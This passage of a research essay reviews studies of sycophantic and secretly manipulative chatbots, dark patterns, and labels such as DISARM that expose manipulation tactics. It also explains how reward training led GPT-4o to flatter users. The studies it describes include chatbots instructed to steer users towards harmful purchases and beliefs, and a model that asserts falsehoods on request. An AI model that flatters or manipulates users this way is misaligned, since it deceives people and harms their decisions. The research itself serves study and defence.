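In another study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person had a three-turn conversation with each of three chatbots, then chose between them. One chatbot affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one questioned them. All three ran on the same model, and participants knew them only as Models A, B and C.

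Of the three chatbots, 54.6% of participants most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the order in which they tried the chatbots nor the topic made a detectable difference. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it had given the most objective advice.

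These participants seem to have wanted something other than good advice, and they were fairly clear about what it was. In an earlier study in the same series, Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt that it gave them more emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and recognised their strengths more (*d* = 0.73), but the two groups rated the practical advice about the same.

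However, nobody told the 500 participants which chatbot was flattering them. Someone who chose the flattering one because it "understood me best" may have believed that it did, in which case the choice shows how well unnoticed flattery works. The experiment shows that people prefer sycophancy, but not whether they would still prefer it if they recognised it.

More sycophancy does not necessarily make a chatbot more popular. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini model. They instructed one to put accuracy above agreement, one to be gently sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. In one study, 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people each used one version to get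 feedback on emails they had written.

When a simulated user kept insisting on a different answer to a factual question, the accurate version answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. But the accurate version's users rated it less respectful and less satisfying than users of each other version rated theirs, although Naveed and Fain had told it to stay respectful.

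Users rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the version without instructions, which was already quite sycophantic. On one test, that version agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. So people may want some agreement, which ordinary chatbots already supply, and gain little from more. But each group had only about 50 people, which is too few to detect small differences.

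### Aware of the design, influenced anyway

People knowingly accepted manipulation before chatbots. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 British adults about dark patterns on websites in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*. The title comes from a participant talking about video streaming and booking accommodation, who added that being manipulated in this way was ridiculous.

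The researchers showed each participant ten screens for 10 to 40 seconds each. Nine of the screens contained dark patterns. Participants described anything that might influence their behaviour. The researchers then explained each design, and participants rated how likely it was to influence them and how acceptable they found it, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows four of the nine designs.

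| Design | Spotted it | Likely to influence me | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button that insults people who decline ("No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes") | 71% | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| A shop page that steers buyers towards a price with insurance | 54% | −0.49 | −1.00 |
| A hotel page warning that few rooms are left | 84% | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| A streaming service that plays the next episode automatically | 49% | 0.72 | 0.74 |

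People easily spotted the insulting button and thought it would have little effect on them. They spotted the hotel warning even more easily but thought it would probably influence them. Automatic playback had the highest ratings of the nine designs for both influence and acceptability, and was the only one people found acceptable on average. They rated it after the researchers had explained what might be manipulative about it, so this is fairly good evidence that people can understand a manipulative design and approve of it.

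General awareness that websites can influence you was no protection, since people who agreed strongly that online designs influenced them expected the nine examples to influence them more. Spotting particular dark patterns seemed to help a little. For each additional one that people spotted, their total influence rating, which could range from −18 to 18, fell by 0.58. Someone who spotted all nine would score about 5 points lower than someone who spotted none, or a little over half a point per design.

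As the researchers acknowledge, these findings rest on what participants said would influence them, not on whether they bought anything or watched another episode. People who are good at spotting dark patterns may be overconfident about resisting them, while people who expect to be influenced may know themselves well. Participants were also much more worried about manipulative websites influencing other people (0.60 on the same scale) than about being influenced themselves (−0.29), which suggests that many underestimate their own susceptibility. The study therefore shows that many people who know about dark patterns expect to be influenced by them anyway, but experiments that record behaviour are needed to find out how often they are right.

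### A reasonable choice or a failed defence

Knowingly accepting flattery can be seen as a sensible choice of comfort. People who cry at a sad film know the director meant to make them cry, and they bought a ticket partly for that reason. Denise seems to be in the same position if she enjoys compliments she does not believe. She gets a pleasant start to her morning's writing, and perhaps she writes more because of it.

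It is not clear that the app manipulates the user under Noggle's account, because it has not led her into a mistake. The company could still be manipulating her under Klenk's account, however happy she is about it, if it did not care whether the compliments gave her a reason to subscribe.

Some of the evidence supports this tolerant view. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, participants who talked to the sycophantic versions of the chatbot changed their opinions about as often as those who talked to the accurate version, and their final emails were about as good. Preferring a more agreeable chatbot may do no harm when little depends on its judgement.

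Alternatively, people may notice flattery and understand its purpose but not fully correct for it, then explain their acceptance as a preference. The participant who did not "entirely" believe that she had a very high IQ may have believed it a little. Experiments on discounted flattery suggest that people tend to correct too little, especially when the uncorrected judgement is pleasant.

People may also accept a tactic because resisting seems pointless. One participant whom Shi and colleagues count as accepting said that everyone expected advertising in chatbots to be part of the business model, which sounds more like resignation than approval. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues found that people were unsure whether manipulative designs could harm them. People who do not know how a tactic might harm them can hardly have weighed that harm against the comfort.

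In one of Shi and colleagues' scenarios, a user told the chatbot that they had stopped taking their medication and felt they were on a spiritual path, and the chatbot replied that it was proud of them. One participant found this heart-warming until she read another reply, which sympathised but recommended talking to a doctor. She then wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" and felt that the first reply had deceived her. In ordinary use, people don't see a second reply that shows them what the flattery left out.

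The downsides can also take weeks to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, often something unwise they had done or were considering. Compared with people who had the neutral chatbot, those with the sycophantic one felt more understood, felt better after their conversations and were more inclined to act on its advice, which was more self-centred than the neutral chatbot's.

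By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20), although they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think this is because a chatbot that always understands you makes the people around you seem less understanding by comparison. They found no sign that the sycophantic chatbot improved general well-being more than the other chatbots did.

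The differences are small, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. But users would find them hard to anticipate, because every conversation went well. The 500 people who picked a favourite chatbot chose after nine turns in total, long before these differences could have influenced their choice.

Whether it is reasonable to knowingly accept flattery therefore seems to depend on what people do with it. Denise can harmlessly enjoy being told that she has a rare ear for dialogue. But if she uses the compliment to decide whether the story is ready to send to a magazine, she has treated it as evidence, even if she says she doesn't believe it. People who ask a chatbot for personal advice are nearly always in this position, whereas film-goers seldom are, because a film does not usually offer an opinion on a decision they are about to make.

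Researchers could test which description fits more people by repeating the choice between three chatbots, this time telling participants which one flatters and what that tends to do to its users. They could then see whether participants still choose it and still judge their own situation accurately. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether such information changes people's preferences, but they doubt that offering users a choice of styles will solve the problem, since most of their participants chose sycophancy.

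The answer would also affect which designs are worth opposing. *All in one stroke?* (Rossi and Bongard-Blanchy, 2021) proposes eliminating dark patterns that people find unacceptable and raising awareness of those they accept, perhaps because the benefits make up for them. This respects people who have made an informed choice. But if acceptance is often a sign that a tactic has worked, the proposal is most lenient towards the most effective designs. It would keep automatic playback, which people rated both the most influential and the most acceptable of the nine designs, and add a warning.

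## When recognition does protect

In the right circumstances, knowing what a persuader is doing protects people well, even though some people enjoy flattery they have seen through and others see through it but fail to resist. The best recent evidence comes from experiments with chatbots secretly instructed to change users' minds. To judge how much a warning helps, we need to know how much these chatbots sway people who get no warning.

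### What happens without a warning

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three everyday decisions each. Some people chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to deal with personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that looked like a scam, one that exceeded the budget and a cheap one that tied the buyer to a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again.

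All the chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version had instructions to help the user. Another had a secret instruction to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same secret aim and a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, charm and guilt trips.

After discussing a purchase with the helpful version, people moved to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases, compared with 61.4% for the version with a secret aim and 59.6% for the version that also had the list of tactics. For personal problems, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. These percentages include people who switched from one harmful option to another, so they overstate how many gave up a good choice. The decisions were also hypothetical, so a bad choice had no real consequences.

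At least three-quarters of the people in each group described their chatbot as helpful. When the researchers asked for general impressions, without mentioning manipulation, some people wrote that the chatbot seemed to have a motive of its own. Among those deciding about purchases, 13.2% of people with the secretly steering chatbot (5 people) wrote this, compared with 28.9% of those whose chatbot also had the list of tactics (11 people). People seem to have suspected the second chatbot more, yet it swayed them just as often. But these numbers are small, and nobody knows when the 11 became suspicious. If they worked out the motive only while filling in the questionnaire, their suspicion came too late to affect their decisions.

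Scores on a reactance questionnaire did not predict who moved towards a harmful option, perhaps because most of these people thought they were getting help.

Another study, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), measured beliefs. Its 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, each chose a question they might really ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing. They rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They rated it again after exchanging five to ten messages with a chatbot that had a harmful hidden aim, a benevolent one or none.

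The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful aim. Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but this figure counts changes in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation.

Shen and colleagues also ran existing tools for detecting manipulative language on all the conversations. The tools' ratings were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved, and even the best, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the change. Blatantly manipulative wording may therefore have little effect, and people who watch only for it may miss the milder replies that influence them most.

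### Labels inside the conversation

Shen then worked with another team to build DISARM, a chat window meant to protect users by showing them which tactics a chatbot is using and what it may be using them for (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*).

After the chatbot's third reply, a notice appears in the middle of the screen. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifies the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. It also marks earlier manipulative replies, so users discover that the manipulation began while the conversation still seemed ordinary. After a short tutorial, a small tag appears under each manipulative reply. Clicking the tag highlights the manipulative phrase, names the tactic, explains in a sentence how it may be working and describes its hidden aim. Users can also open a summary of the whole conversation,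 laid out like a nutrition label, that ends with a note on what a healthier assistant would have done.

The researchers chose this design after interviewing 12 people who had tried a prototype. They hardly used a permanent side panel full of details, but they noticed the tags. One had felt the chatbot pushing but "didn't know how" until a tag labelled the pressure. The first chatbot was often so blatant that people recognised the manipulation themselves and lost interest in the tags, so the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

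In that experiment, 488 American adults rated how much they believed eight statements and how confident they were in each rating. The statements were those on which people's beliefs had shifted most in Shen and colleagues' study. Each participant then chose a topic from those they had rated low on both belief and confidence. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had a harmful hidden aim related to the topic. For instance, it encouraged people who asked about managing money to take big risks. The researchers randomly assigned 238 people to see DISARM's labels and 250 to see an ordinary chat window. Participants sent seven to ten messages and then rated the statement again.

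The average rating of the harmful statement rose from 37.5 to 52.8 without labels, from mild disbelief to about the midpoint, and from 35.5 to 38.8 with them. The average belief shift was 78% smaller with labels, at 3.3 points compared with 15.3. The effect size (*d* = 0.50) means that a person with labels would have moved less in the direction the chatbot was pushing than a person without them about 64% of the time.

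The labels did not protect everyone completely. The labelled group probably still moved a little on average (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 6.2 points), and individual shifts varied widely. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the labels did not leave people less sure of themselves.

### Lower trust, but a smaller change in plans

Before revealing the hidden aim to everyone, Smith and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the chatbot and its advice. The table shows four of the ten ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

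| Rating | No labels | Labels | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| Its advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | 0.67 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

The labels reduced people's trust in the chatbot's character more than their intention to follow its advice. Some of that gap may be sensible, because a biased adviser can still offer a good tip and the question was only about following "some" of the advice. But the gap could also be a sign that the last step of a successful defence is harder than the earlier ones.

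DISARM gives users no instructions on how to respond, so the researchers examined what people with labels did on their own. They sorted all 1,927 messages these people sent. In 40.5%, the user carried on with the conversation, although some of these messages came before the first notice. In 28.4%, the user disputed the chatbot's claims, for example by demanding citations. In 24.0%, the user tried to redirect it, for example by asking for the other side of the argument, and in only 4.6% did the user challenge its motives.

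People who more often carried on without objecting moved further towards the chatbot's aim (correlation 0.28). Those who more often disputed its claims moved slightly less (−0.13). Accusing the chatbot of manipulation was not reliably linked to moving less in its direction, although people who did so changed their ratings less overall. These correlations are weak, and stubborn people may be more likely both to argue and to keep their opinions. Still, the results hint that questioning the advice is at least as good a defence as accusing the chatbot of manipulation.

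### How much weight the experiment can bear

DISARM's labels were accurate because the researchers could use the chatbot's plan, which users of an ordinary chatbot would not have. The chatbot planned its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (between 0.35 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect). An automatic classifier hardly agreed with either of them (between 0.01 and 0.11). The experiment therefore shows how much good labels can help, but the researchers could not produce such labels without the chatbot's plan.

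The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so people who pushed back after reading a label faced less pressure than they might elsewhere. The companion chatbot Jessie, for example, sometimes answered an objection with another emotional appeal. DISARM's effect could be smaller against a chatbot that persists.

People may instead have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Participants had just learned that the chatbot was steering them towards a particular belief when they had to rate that belief again, so they could easily have guessed that they were supposed to resist. Smith and colleagues do not discuss this problem. The small shift that remained in the labelled group is slight evidence against it, since someone trying to please could have reported no shift at all. A better test would record behaviour, such as how much of a bonus people put into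 a risky investment, or ask about the belief weeks later in an apparently unrelated survey.

Part of the rise in both groups may also have come from the way people chose topics. Participants discussed statements they had rated low, and when people rate something unusually low, their next rating tends to be a little higher even if nothing has happened in between. This would not explain the 12-point difference between the groups, so that difference is a more reliable result than the 78% figure.

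The experiment also did not show whether labels made people more discerning or merely more suspicious. Every chatbot in it was manipulative, so distrusting everything was a good strategy. Labelling some honest advice could have shown whether people rejected that too. There is one sign of broader suspicion. By the end, after everyone had learned about the manipulation, the labelled group's belief that AI assistants generally have their users' best interests at heart had fallen from 4.61 to 4.18 on a seven-point scale, while the other group's had hardly changed.

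The biggest gap for flattery is that the researchers did not report results by tactic. Flattery was one of 17 tactics the chatbot could use, along with guilt, fear, scarcity and appeals to authority. The labels may have worked well against invented experts but poorly against compliments. The experiment also measured belief in a statement, whereas a compliment may mainly affect how people feel about themselves and whoever praised them.

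Participants also gave their ratings straight after the conversation and without a deadline, when they were best able to use what they had learned. DISARM's users might lose their protection after a few days, as the readers of Chan and Sengupta's department store leaflet did. And because the researchers had made the chatbot subtle, the experiment mainly concerns people who would otherwise have missed the manipulation. Giving them the missing knowledge helped, but the experiment does not explain what would help Denise, who recognises her app's tactics unaided.

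### Older evidence for warnings and training

Research from before chatbots makes a protective effect of roughly this size believable. Some of it concerns forewarning, which means telling people that someone is about to try to persuade them. Smith and colleagues cite Wood and Quinn's two 2003 meta-analyses of forewarning as evidence that warnings increase resistance by making people examine a message more closely. Other research concerns inoculation, which means showing people a weakened version of an argument along with its refutation so that they can resist the full version later. Smith and colleagues cite Banas and Rains's 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation for pooled effects of about *d* = 0.35 to 0.43, somewhat smaller than the effect in the DISARM experiment. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, Eisend and Tarrahi's meta-analysis, also supports a protective effect.

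These averages combine people with different amounts of attention to spare. In the experiments by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), people who were busy dealing with a salesperson judged the salesperson more sincere than onlookers did, unless something made the sales motive obvious enough for even busy people to take it into account. A label can therefore help by pointing out tactics that people might be too busy to notice. DISARM's users did not have to search each reply for tactics while also thinking about their finances.

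People also need to believe that the danger applies to them. Sagarin, Cialdini, Rice and Serna (2002) trained people to distinguish advertisements that used genuine authorities from those that used bogus ones. The training made the bogus advertisements less persuasive and the genuine ones more persuasive. The DISARM experiment could not test this kind of discernment. In the last of their three studies, the training worked best when the researchers first showed people that a deceptive advertisement had just fooled them. Without that demonstration, people can easily assume that the lesson is for someone else.

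DISARM's first notice gives a similar demonstration by marking tactics in replies the user has already read. This may be one of DISARM's most useful features, but the researchers tested the whole interface at once, so they cannot separate the notice's effect from that of the tags or the summary.

### Disclosures that change little

Telling readers whether an AI or a human wrote a message seems to protect them much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read policy messages that were labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or left unlabelled. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far views moved, how accurate people judged the messages to be or whether they meant to share them.

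The results of other studies conflict to some extent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice or pass it on. People may judge an argument unpersuasive and still be moved by it, so these results may conflict less than they seem to.

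The label "An AI wrote this" is a weak warning because it does not identify anything wrong with the message. An AI can write a sound argument, so a reader who believes the label still has to decide whether this one is sound. The label also does not indicate whose interests the message serves or in which direction readers should correct their judgement. People who ignore the label when judging the argument may be reasonable to do so.

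The evidence on warnings about defaults is more troubling. A default is the option that applies unless a person changes it, and people tend to keep it. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2017), in *Warning*, studied this with hypothetical advance directives, which record the medical treatments people would want if they became too ill to say. Some participants received a form with answers already ticked in favour of comfort, others a form ticked in favour of prolonging life. The researchers told participants about the defaults either before they filled in the form or afterwards, when they could revise it. The defaults kept their effect in both cases.

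*Warning*, an earlier talk on the same study (Hagmann, 2014), describes the notice, which told participants that this was research on defaults and that others had a form with the opposite answers ticked. Participants could therefore see that the ticked answers were not a doctor's recommendation. This study resembles the paradox more closely than the research on AI labels does, because people understood the influence and did not escape it.

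But the notice did not suggest that anyone stood to gain from participants' choices, or that the answer already ticked was wrong for them. Someone with no firm view on end-of-life treatment could read the notice, believe it and leave the form as it was. Participants may also have taken less care because the form was hypothetical.

### Flattery that gives itself away

Flattery can also be so heavy that people turn against the flatterer without any label. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot. Its tone was either full of praise or neutral, and it either adopted the user's view or kept presenting both sides.

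Sun and Wang warn that constant agreement can make a very friendly chatbot seem inauthentic, based on how people rated chatbots' authenticity on a seven-point scale. People gave the praising chatbot 3.55 when it adopted their view and 4.03 when it stayed balanced. They rated the neutral chatbot higher when it adopted their view (4.09) than when it stayed balanced (3.71). People tended to trust the chatbots they found authentic.

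The participants' comments show that they saw agreement differently when it came with praise. Of the roughly 56 people whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot agreed with him in a neutral tone thought it did so because his arguments were good, not because it was designed to.

The chatbot lost trust by overdoing its flattery, but its users do not seem to have become more critical of themselves. Among people whose chatbot praised and agreed with them, 67.9% kept or strengthened their original opinion of driverless cars. The figure was 72.9% with the neutral chatbot that agreed and about 60% with the balanced chatbots. Sun and Wang did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and average opinions did not change significantly with any of the chatbots. People also rated the praising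 chatbot only slightly more complimentary and friendly than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81). The study is therefore better evidence about how people judge a flatterer than about whether judging one harshly protects them.

In one experiment, people relied less on a chatbot when they could catch it being wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people worked on a task with a chatbot's help. One group's chatbot repeated false statements that matched what the user seemed to believe. These users showed trust in it only 58% of the time and said they trusted it less afterwards, while trust rose in the comparison group. The chatbot was being sycophantic about facts, though, which people can check much more easily than a compliment about a short story.

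### What turns recognition into resistance

These studies differ in their topics, participants and measures, so comparing them can only suggest conditions under which knowing about a tactic protects people from it. A single experiment would have to test those conditions.

The clearest clue about timing comes from the end of the DISARM experiment, when the researchers revealed the chatbot's hidden aim to everyone. People who had seen no labels then lowered their intention to act on its advice from 4.24 to 3.63 on the seven-point scale. Labelled participants were already at 3.23 before the reveal and dropped to 2.81 after it. Learning the truth afterwards helped, but it left people more willing to act on the advice than learning it during the conversation did. By the time of the reveal, the unlabelled group had already taken in seven or more replies as honest advice. The labelled group also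 received far more detail, so timing may explain only part of the gap.

Naming the motive seems to matter because it tells people which way to correct. A user who learns that a chatbot is meant to steer them towards financial risks can be more cautious, but learning only that a chatbot wrote the message doesn't tell them how to adjust. The source of the information matters too. Sah and colleagues' experiments showed that an adviser who admits a personal interest can be harder to refuse. In DISARM, the information came from the chat window around the conversation, so users did not have to respond to a confession.

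Even a clear warning helps only if people give it some attention. DISARM interrupts users once, then lets them look at the details when they want to. They can also take their time, because the chatbot waits for their next message. People who are upset, in a hurry or absorbed in the conversation may find it harder to use the same labels. Smith and colleagues did not test this, but Campbell and Kirmani's findings on busy shoppers suggest that a motive has to be very obvious for distracted people to notice it.

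Finally, people need a useful way to act on what they know. Users who are given investment advice can ask for sources, ask for the case against or refuse, but praise is harder to respond to. Denise cannot easily argue that she lacks a rare ear for dialogue, and accusing the app of flattery would not tell her how good her opening is. She would do better to ask a question whose answer could disappoint her, such as which paragraph an editor would cut, and to ask someone who is not selling her a subscription. On the cancellation screen, she only needs a cancel button that she can find.

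## How emotional interfaces use the effect, and what limits them

The company that made Denise's app decides whether she can find the cancel button and how hard the app pushes her to stay before she reaches it. A harsh design may make her angry, and angry customers complain and leave. A warm design can keep working after she notices the tactic, because people who see through kindness often have nothing to complain about.

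### What harsh designs cost

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how much dark patterns increased acceptance of an offer and how angry they made people. They asked nearly 2,000 American adults about privacy, then offered them identity theft protection, free at first and then $2.99 or $8.99 a month. Some people saw a plain choice between accepting and declining. Others saw a mild dark pattern, which marked acceptance as recommended, put refusal behind an "other options" button and then made people state that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added screens about the dangers of identity theft, which people had to sit through before they could refuse, and a confusing final question.

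| Design | Signed up | Anger compared with the plain offer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | 11.3% | – |
| Mild dark pattern | 25.8% | No clear difference |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 41.9% | Much greater |

The aggressive design got the most sign-ups, so anger did not stop people from buying. The harm to the company would come later, in complaints and cancellations, which the experiment did not track. The mild design more than doubled sign-ups without provoking a backlash, which makes it the safer choice for a company that wants to keep its customers. Tripling the price barely changed how many people signed up. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild design than well-educated people.

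The mild design was not especially warm, and the researchers did not sort people by whether they had recognised the tactic. The experiment therefore shows only that a design can influence people a good deal without annoying them. The companion apps' "one more thing" farewell fits the same pattern.

Anger helps people take the last of the four steps in a successful defence, which is to act. Denise can decide that a compliment is sales patter and still be in a pleasant mood and feel no urge to cancel. If the app insulted her, she would have a reason to leave.

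Karpas describes users' vigilance as a double-edged sword, because companies that lose customers over the tactics people notice will keep the ones they miss.

### Shaming the person who declines

Confirmshaming means wording a refusal to make the person who chooses it seem foolish or bad. The "lame clothes" button in Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' survey is a crude example, and the statement about not wanting to protect one's data is subtler. In a second experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, this kind of loaded wording worked moderately well. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making refusal take more effort worked better, while messages urging people to act at once had no effect.

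Shaming has an obvious purpose, and people can dislike it and still comply, because the accept button lets them avoid declaring something unpleasant about themselves. The car salesman's praise for the professional driver works in the same way, but it doesn't insult people who refuse.

### When interfaces act like people

Many apps now send messages that read like personal notes to a single user. For *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023) asked 80 smartphone users in English-speaking countries about automated messages that had bothered them. Eleven of the 80 then kept a diary of unwanted notifications for about a week, gave interviews and joined workshops.

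The researchers describe four tactics as social dark patterns:

- Playing on emotions, as when an app claims to be sad that the user is leaving or makes them feel bad for ignoring it. This came up in 21% of survey responses.
- Being pushy, through orders, nagging or capital letters (26%).
- "Mothering", the researchers' word for an anxious, parental tone, such as a bedtime reminder that made one person feel bad for not being sleepy (8%).
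- Being passive-aggressive, as in a message from the language app Duolingo in which one cartoon character reports that the user is ignoring another (6%).

Participants knew that a person had scripted these messages. One still reacted to machines as if they were people, and said, "I anthropomorphise more than I would like." Recognising this tendency did not stop it, although the evidence is only one person's account of themselves.

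The study also suggests that warm designs carry risks for companies. Participants disliked unearned friendliness from apps. They compared it to a stranger in the street using a pet name, and they asked what the company wanted from them. One user found it patronising when an investing app told them "well done". In the survey, 39% of responses concerned systems that faked understanding or concern, usually in messages obviously sent to everyone. The researchers call such failures social anti-patterns, meaning designs that irritate people in ways the designers did not foresee. For example, one participant climbed a mountain for the first time and was then notified that they had reached 73% of their step goal.

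Once people recognise warmth as a tactic, it therefore seems to keep working only where it suits the relationship. A friendly tone from a bank makes people think about the bank's motives, while users of a companion app want friendliness. Alberts and colleagues' participants also thought that a familiar tone might become more appropriate with time, which gives a companion with a year of shared conversations an advantage over a notification.

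The researchers asked only about bad experiences, so their results could not include friendly messages that people liked or never noticed. People who call a tactic "fake" may still respond to it. Some said emotional appeals did not persuade them, but the researchers did not record what those people did next.

### How a chatbot can learn to flatter

Someone had to write Denise's cancellation screen, but training can lead a chatbot to flatter users even when nobody wrote the flattery or wanted it.

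Developers train a model first on a very large amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind of reply more likely. The signals can cover accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. If people rate pleasing answers slightly higher, training favours pleasing answers over a huge number of replies.

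In an example with invented numbers, Denise asks a chatbot about her story, and the model can write an honest reply or a flattering one. A signal for quality gives the honest reply 8 points and the flattering one 6, while a signal for user approval gives them 5 and 9. If *w* is the weight on user approval, the honest reply scores 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w* and the flattering one scores 6(1 − *w*) + 9*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is one third. Training favours the honest reply below that weight and the flattering one above it, even though the signals stay the same and nobody asks for compliments.

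Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

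Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' approval and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's written instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began withdrawing the update the next day.

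The trial could hardly have had a different result. Users' approval is good evidence when a model is helping people, but it cannot reveal that a model has become better at winning approval. Similarly, a company that judged Denise's app by how much she enjoyed it could not tell whether the compliment was true.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy. Training may not be the whole explanation, though. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI first tried to fix the behaviour by changing those instructions.

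Ordinary chatbots may still tend to validate their users. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular chatbot with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who had the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

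### What developers report about sycophancy in 2026

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to change the model's training and instructions. It also noted that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let personality and similar problems block a launch, even when user trials look good. Later in 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

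OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the model GPT-6 Astra, lists the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety. They concern hacking, resistance to misuse, monitoring and similar matters. None mentions sycophancy, though the company may well still measure it.

Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, which Vennemeyer and colleagues had found prone to overpraise on moral questions. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for those that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The same effort may have caused both changes, because a model that learns to avoid unearned praise can also learn to withhold deserved praise.

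A model that rarely flatters by default can still flatter on request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that when the model judged the harm to be low, it followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false more often than recent Claude models did. Companies that build apps on a model write such instructions. "Tell writers that their openings are stunning" looks like a low-harm example, although Anthropic did not describe that case.

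Anthropic finds such changes with an automated audit. One AI model holds about 4,100 sessions with the model being tested, based on some 2,100 scenarios, and another model scores the transcripts on several dozen traits. The company says the scores depend on the choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. They can show that one model is more sycophantic than another, but they don't measure how often real users receive unearned praise or how it affects them.

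### A test that picks the wrong farewell

A company can also end up with a manipulative design through ordinary product testing. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the company behind Denise's writing app tests two replies to users who say goodbye. Ten thousand subscribers get "Bye, good luck with the chapter." Another 10,000 get "Before you go, I noticed one thing about your last chapter." Each subscriber pays $12 and says goodbye about 20 times a month.

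| Result | Plain farewell | "One thing" farewell |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes in the app after a goodbye | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Subscribers who cancel within two weeks | 150 | 160 |
| Subscribers who cancel within 90 days | 900 | 1,200 |
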